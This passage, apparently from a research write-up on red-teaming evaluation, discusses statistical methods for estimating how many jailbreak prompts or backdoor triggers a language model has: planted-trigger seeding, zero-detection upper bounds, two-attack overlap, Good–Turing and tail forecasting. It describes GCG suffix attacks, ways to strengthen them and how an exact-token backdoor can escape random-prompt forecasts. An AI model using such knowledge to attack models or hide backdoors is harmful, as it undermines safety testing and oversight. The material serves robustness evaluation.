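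If planted triggers are easier or harder to find than natural prompts, the estimate is off by the same factor. If they are twice as easy to find, the true total in the example is about 40, and the interval from 5 to 89 doesn't account for this error. The error can be much larger. The original attack on Yang's image defence had a planted recall of 26% and a natural recall of about 1%, so error seeding would have underestimated the total by a factor of more than 20.

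### When the attack finds nothing natural

Robustness claims usually rest on attacks that found no natural prompts. In that case $m$ is zero, and both the seeding formula and the modified formula give a total of zero, whether the attack recovered 6 planted triggers or all 40.

An upper bound is more informative. If the attack finds each natural prompt with probability $r$, independently of the others, it misses all $N$ of them with probability $(1-r)^N$. The bound is the largest $N$ for which this probability is at least 0.05.

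| Recall per prompt | Largest total not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 58 |
| 0.15 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0 |

An attack with a recall of 0.15 has a 5.4% chance of missing all of 18 prompts and a 4.6% chance of missing all of 19. If it finds none, we can rule out 19 or more at 95% confidence, but not 18. The true number may well be zero, but ruling out even one prompt at this confidence level takes a recall above 0.95.

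These figures treat recall as known. If the evaluator must estimate recall from the 6 recoveries out of 40, the random-draw calculation applies again. The upper bound is then the largest $N$ for which six draws from $40 + N$ inputs would include at least one natural prompt at most 95% of the time. This raises the bound from 18 to 24. If the attack recovered no planted triggers, there would be no upper bound.

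Mills's own rule for this case, according to Pfleeger, is that a team that plants 10 faults, finds them all and finds no natural ones can claim 10/11, or 91%, confidence that the program has no natural faults. If there were one natural fault, it would be equally likely to turn up at any of 11 places in the order of discovery, and the team would miss it only if it came last. F. R. Richards extended the rule to searches that find only some of the planted faults. Finding 6 out of 40 gives a confidence of 6/41, or 15%.

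Pfleeger describes such a figure as the probability that the program is free of faults, but that probability also depends on the prior. If the prior probability of a single natural fault is 0.8, the probability that the fault exists is still 0.27 after a clean search.

### How wind-farm surveys handle zero carcasses

Biologists who count the birds and bats killed by wind turbines also have to estimate how many they missed, because searchers overlook some carcasses, scavengers take others, and some fall outside the searched area. *Evidence of Absence (v2.0) Software User Guide* (Dalthorp, Huso and Dail, 2017) describes the method that the US Geological Survey developed for these surveys. Field workers place carcasses at known locations and record how long they last and how many the searchers find. According to Huso (2016), search teams come across these marked carcasses during normal monitoring,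 so the trial measures the teams' ordinary performance.

The results give an overall detection rate $g$, which corresponds to recall. It accounts for several separate ways a carcass can be missed. If half of the carcasses fall in the searched area, 60% of those last until the next search, and searchers see half of what remains, $g$ is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.15.

Dividing the number of carcasses found by $g$ estimates the total, as in error seeding. Dalthorp and colleagues warn that this estimate "collapses entirely" when searchers find none. Their software starts from a prior on the number of deaths, updates it with the search results, and reports an upper bound that the number of deaths is, for example, 95% likely not to exceed. If searchers find no carcasses, the detection rate is known, and the prior treats every total as equally likely, the bounds match those in the table above, including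 18 at a rate of 0.15. The 2017 version uses a different default prior, which often gives a lower bound when searchers find few carcasses.

Huso, Dalthorp and Dail (2015) found in *Estimating wind-turbine-caused bird and bat fatality when zero carcasses are observed* that the choice of prior and the uncertainty in the detection rate $g$ clearly affected the bound when $g$ was below about 0.15, but hardly mattered above about 0.45. An evaluator with a recall of 0.15 should therefore show the bound under several priors.

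The software can also allow for carcasses that get harder to find each time searchers miss them. Attacks can behave the same way. If an attack finds 15% of prompts on its first run, and its chance of finding each remaining prompt halves with every further run, it will never find more than about 27% of them.

Discoveries made outside the planned search should be analyzed separately. A USGS study considers a site that is formally searched only in the first year, with a detection rate of 0.15. Over the next four years, maintenance crews might find carcasses by chance. Users who report jailbreaks after a model's release are like these crews. An evaluator can't divide the number of user reports by the attack's measured recall, because nobody planted triggers to measure how many prompts users miss.

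### How a weak attack can be almost certain to succeed

The upper bound of 18 implies that an attack with 15% recall per prompt would probably find something if there were many prompts. With 20 independent working inputs, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.15)^{20} \approx 0.96$$

Planted recall for a single trigger can be 15% even when natural recall, the chance of finding at least one natural prompt, is 96%. If an attack finds nothing, that is strong evidence against there being many vulnerabilities but only weak evidence against there being just one.

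The following example shows both effects. Before the attack, the evaluator assigns 20% probability to each of five possible numbers of working inputs. The attack has 15% recall per input and finds none of them.

| Working inputs | Before the attack | After it fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 43% |
| 1 | 20% | 36% |
| 5 | 20% | 19% |
| 20 | 20% | 2% |
| 100 | 20% | Less than 0.1% |

The probability that the model is vulnerable falls from 80% to 57%. The two largest totals of working inputs become very unlikely, but the probability of exactly one almost doubles. Applying the single-trigger recall of 0.15 directly would have lowered the probability of vulnerability only to 77%. The correct figure could be 77% or much lower, depending on how many working inputs a vulnerable model has.

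### How many suffixes work on one request

No one can count all the working suffixes of realistic length, but experiments give a minimum. Most of the 1,200 GCG suffixes that Ben-Tov and colleagues made for Gemma 2 worked on more than 2% of harmful requests, so the average request had more than 12 working suffixes. The number varies widely between models. Out of 100 ordinary GCG suffixes, about 2 would work on an average request to Llama 3.1 and about 35 on one to Qwen2.5. There may still be some requests on which none of the suffixes works.

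The true numbers must be far larger, because each GCG run returns only one suffix. In *SALSA*, Rajput and Subramanyam (2026) trained a small generator on 1,686 suffixes that GCG had found for those three models, then used it to produce new ones. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that a single GCG search often settles on a suffix when better ones exist. They split the usual 500 steps among several short searches, continued the most promising, and changed how the attack chooses between suffixes. These changes raised the success rate on Llama-2 from 43.7% to 78.7%.

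Putting these numbers into the formula with a recall of 0.15 would be wrong. If a request has millions of working suffixes, a run has a tiny chance of returning any particular one. The 0.15 came from planted triggers, and in a functional test, recovering a trigger may mean finding any of the fragments and near copies that also work. To use 0.15, the evaluator would have to count natural prompts in similar groups.

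### Why clustering weakens the evidence

The 96% figure also holds only if finding one input is independent of finding another. This is probably untrue of working suffixes, because nearly all the GCG attacks that Ben-Tov and colleagues examined relied on the same attention route. An attack may therefore find many suffixes or miss them all, depending on whether it exploits that route.

Rajput and Subramanyam's results support the same conclusion. They tested their generated suffixes only on models that had supplied none of the training suffixes. At least one of the suffixes they sampled worked for 99% of requests to GPT-3.5-Turbo and 45% of requests to GPT-4o. Suffixes with nothing in common would be unlikely to transfer so well.

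Suppose an attack finds 75% of the working inputs in one model out of five and none in the other four. Its average recall is 15%, as before, but its chance of finding at least one working input is only 20%, whether a model has 20 of them or 100. Finding none therefore puts no upper bound on how many the model has.

Unequal difficulty within a model is less harmful if the successes are still independent. If the attack finds each of 10 inputs 30% of the time and never finds the other 10, the average recall is again 15%, and the chance of finding at least one is 97%. The evaluator should therefore check whether recoveries are concentrated in a few models. This matters more here than whether some triggers are harder to find than others.

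### What counts as one vulnerability

Any count of vulnerabilities depends on whether the unit is a string, a family of similar strings, or a mechanism inside the model. Suppose the 40 planted triggers form 10 families of four close variants, and the 6 that the attack recovered belong to 5 of those families. Two of the 3 natural prompts are variants of one suffix. All 3 natural prompts and all 40 planted triggers work by dominating the attention output just before the reply.

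| Unit | Planted | Planted found | Natural found | Estimated natural total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String | 40 | 6 | 3 | 20 |
| Family | 10 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Mechanism | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The same results give a total of 20 strings, 4 families or 1 mechanism, with recall of 15%, 50% and 100% respectively. The 100% figure is almost useless, because recovering one planted mechanism doesn't show how well the attack finds others.

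The best unit for counting vulnerabilities depends on the repair. Each string is a separate problem if the developer blocks exact strings, but the family is a better unit if the developer retrains the model on examples of a suffix and its variants. Ben-Tov and colleagues cut GCG's success sharply by weakening a small share of the attention links, which suggests that some repairs can stop many suffixes at once. In practice, an evaluator can count all the inputs that one repair would stop as a single vulnerability, but can only confirm the grouping after making the repair.

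Evaluators first need written rules for sorting strings into families. Pfleeger describes an IBM scheme for classifying software faults in which every fault belongs to exactly one category and any two developers should choose the same one. Evaluators can test their rules by having two people sort the same strings independently. Evaluators also need to apply the same rules to planted and natural inputs, because dividing a count of natural strings by a recall measured on planted families would mix two units.

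### Overlap between two attacks

Other methods avoid planted triggers altogether. One comes from wildlife surveys, in which biologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. For software, two teams test the same program separately. In Pfleeger's example, one team finds 25 faults, the other finds 30, and 15 are the same. The first team found half of the second team's faults, so it probably found half of all the faults, which makes the total about 50:

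$$\hat N = \frac{25 \times 30}{15} = 50$$

The teams found 40 different faults between them, so about 10 remain.

For language models, the simplest unit to count is the request. If one attack breaks 25 requests in a test set, another breaks 30, and both break 15, about 50 requests are vulnerable. Counting strings would rarely work, because two attacks on the same request are unlikely to return the same suffix.

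The method assumes that the attacks succeed independently. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* identifies two ways this assumption can fail. If some faults are easy for everybody to find, both searches find them, and the estimate is too low because it mostly counts those faults. If the searchers use different techniques, they find different faults, so the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high. Two gradient attacks are likely to have the first problem, while GCG and an attack that writes persuasive stories may have the second.

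Planted triggers can be used to measure how serious the problem is, because their true number is known. Suppose two attacks recover 6 and 10 of the 40 planted triggers, with 4 found by both. The overlap method would estimate a total of 15 instead of 40. The attacks evidently tend to find the same triggers, so their overlap on natural prompts will probably give too low a total as well.

If neither attack finds any vulnerabilities, the overlap formula divides zero by zero and gives no estimate. This happens whether the model is robust or the attacks are too weak to find its vulnerabilities. Most robustness claims rest on failed attacks like these, so overlap can't be used to estimate how much those attacks missed.

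### Good–Turing estimates

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed another approach while working on German naval codes, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. If $n$ observations include $f_1$ kinds that appeared exactly once, that chance is about

$$\frac{f_1}{n}$$

Finding many species only once suggests that many more remain unseen. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this reasoning to fuzzing by treating each program behaviour as a species and each generated input as a chance to discover one.

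Separate runs of an attack from random starting points can serve as the observations. Suppose 1,200 successful runs return 1,200 different suffixes. Each suffix appeared once, so the estimated chance that the next success returns a new one is 100%. If the evaluator sorts the suffixes into 15 families, of which 3 appeared only once, the estimated chance of a new family is 3/1,200, or 0.25%. The search would keep producing new strings indefinitely, but it has almost exhausted the families it can reach, and the estimate doesn't account for families it can't reach.

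If no run succeeds, there are no families to count. Fuzzing researchers therefore count something else, usually the parts of a program's code that each input reaches. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) defines the residual risk as the probability that the next test input reveals a bug, and uses the probability that this input reaches new code as an upper limit. The limit depends on the assumption that undiscovered bugs lie in code the tests haven't reached.

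Language models have no obvious equivalent of unreached code. An evaluator could sample prompts and sort the replies into kinds, assuming that a forbidden reply would count as a new kind. If 12 kinds appeared exactly once among 1,000 replies, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next reply is a new kind is 1.2%. But if the prompts were sampled independently and none of the replies was forbidden, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance of a forbidden reply is already about 0.3%, so the Good–Turing estimate doesn't tighten it.

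Both calculations need random sampling, but most attacks use the results of earlier attempts to choose the next one. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* concludes that residual risk can't be estimated directly for fuzzers that adapt in this way. Steps within one GCG run have the same problem because each builds on the last, so only separate runs count as independent observations.

### Extrapolating from the most dangerous prompts

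A third method is designed for cases in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a prompt which fails once may succeed if someone repeats it often enough. They call the probability that a prompt produces the forbidden behaviour its elicitation probability, $p$. The method has four steps:

1. Sample prompts at random from the kind that users will send.
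2. Measure $p$ for each prompt, from the model's own token probabilities or by sampling many replies.
3. Convert each $p$ to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$, and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each one is.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release.

As a simplified example of what the line predicts, suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10<sup>−5</sup> and the most dangerous in 1,000 has 10<sup>−4</sup>. The size of the exponent falls from 5 to 4, a factor of 0.8, and is predicted to fall by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in prompts, to 3.2 for 10,000 and 2.56 for 100,000. The most dangerous of 100,000 prompts should therefore work about 0.3% of the time.

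Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the prompts, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. In a smaller test based on sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether any prompt would work more than half the time.

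The line also gives an estimate of how many such prompts users will send. If it reaches a probability of 50% at one prompt in 10 million, users who send a billion prompts of that kind will send about 100 that work at least half the time. This total can be small even if the number of possible working inputs is enormous.

The method assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts and that the trend continues beyond the data. Jones and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt to the model. They tested at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, whereas a popular model receives billions. The trend line also depends on only ten prompts, so a different sample can change the forecast.

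Jones and colleagues point out that an automated attack can find failures too rare to matter in practice and miss ones that do matter. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) adds that a targeted search shows where a model fails but not how likely that failure is among ordinary prompts. Its method, RARETRAP, generates prompts from random numbers with a known distribution, so each prompt has a defined probability.

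Extrapolation is least suited to backdoors. If a model's backdoor activates only on an exact ten-token trigger, random prompts will almost never contain that trigger, and their elicitation probabilities may not reveal it. The forecast would then be as low for the poisoned model as for a clean one. Planting such a trigger and repeating the forecast would show whether the method can detect it.
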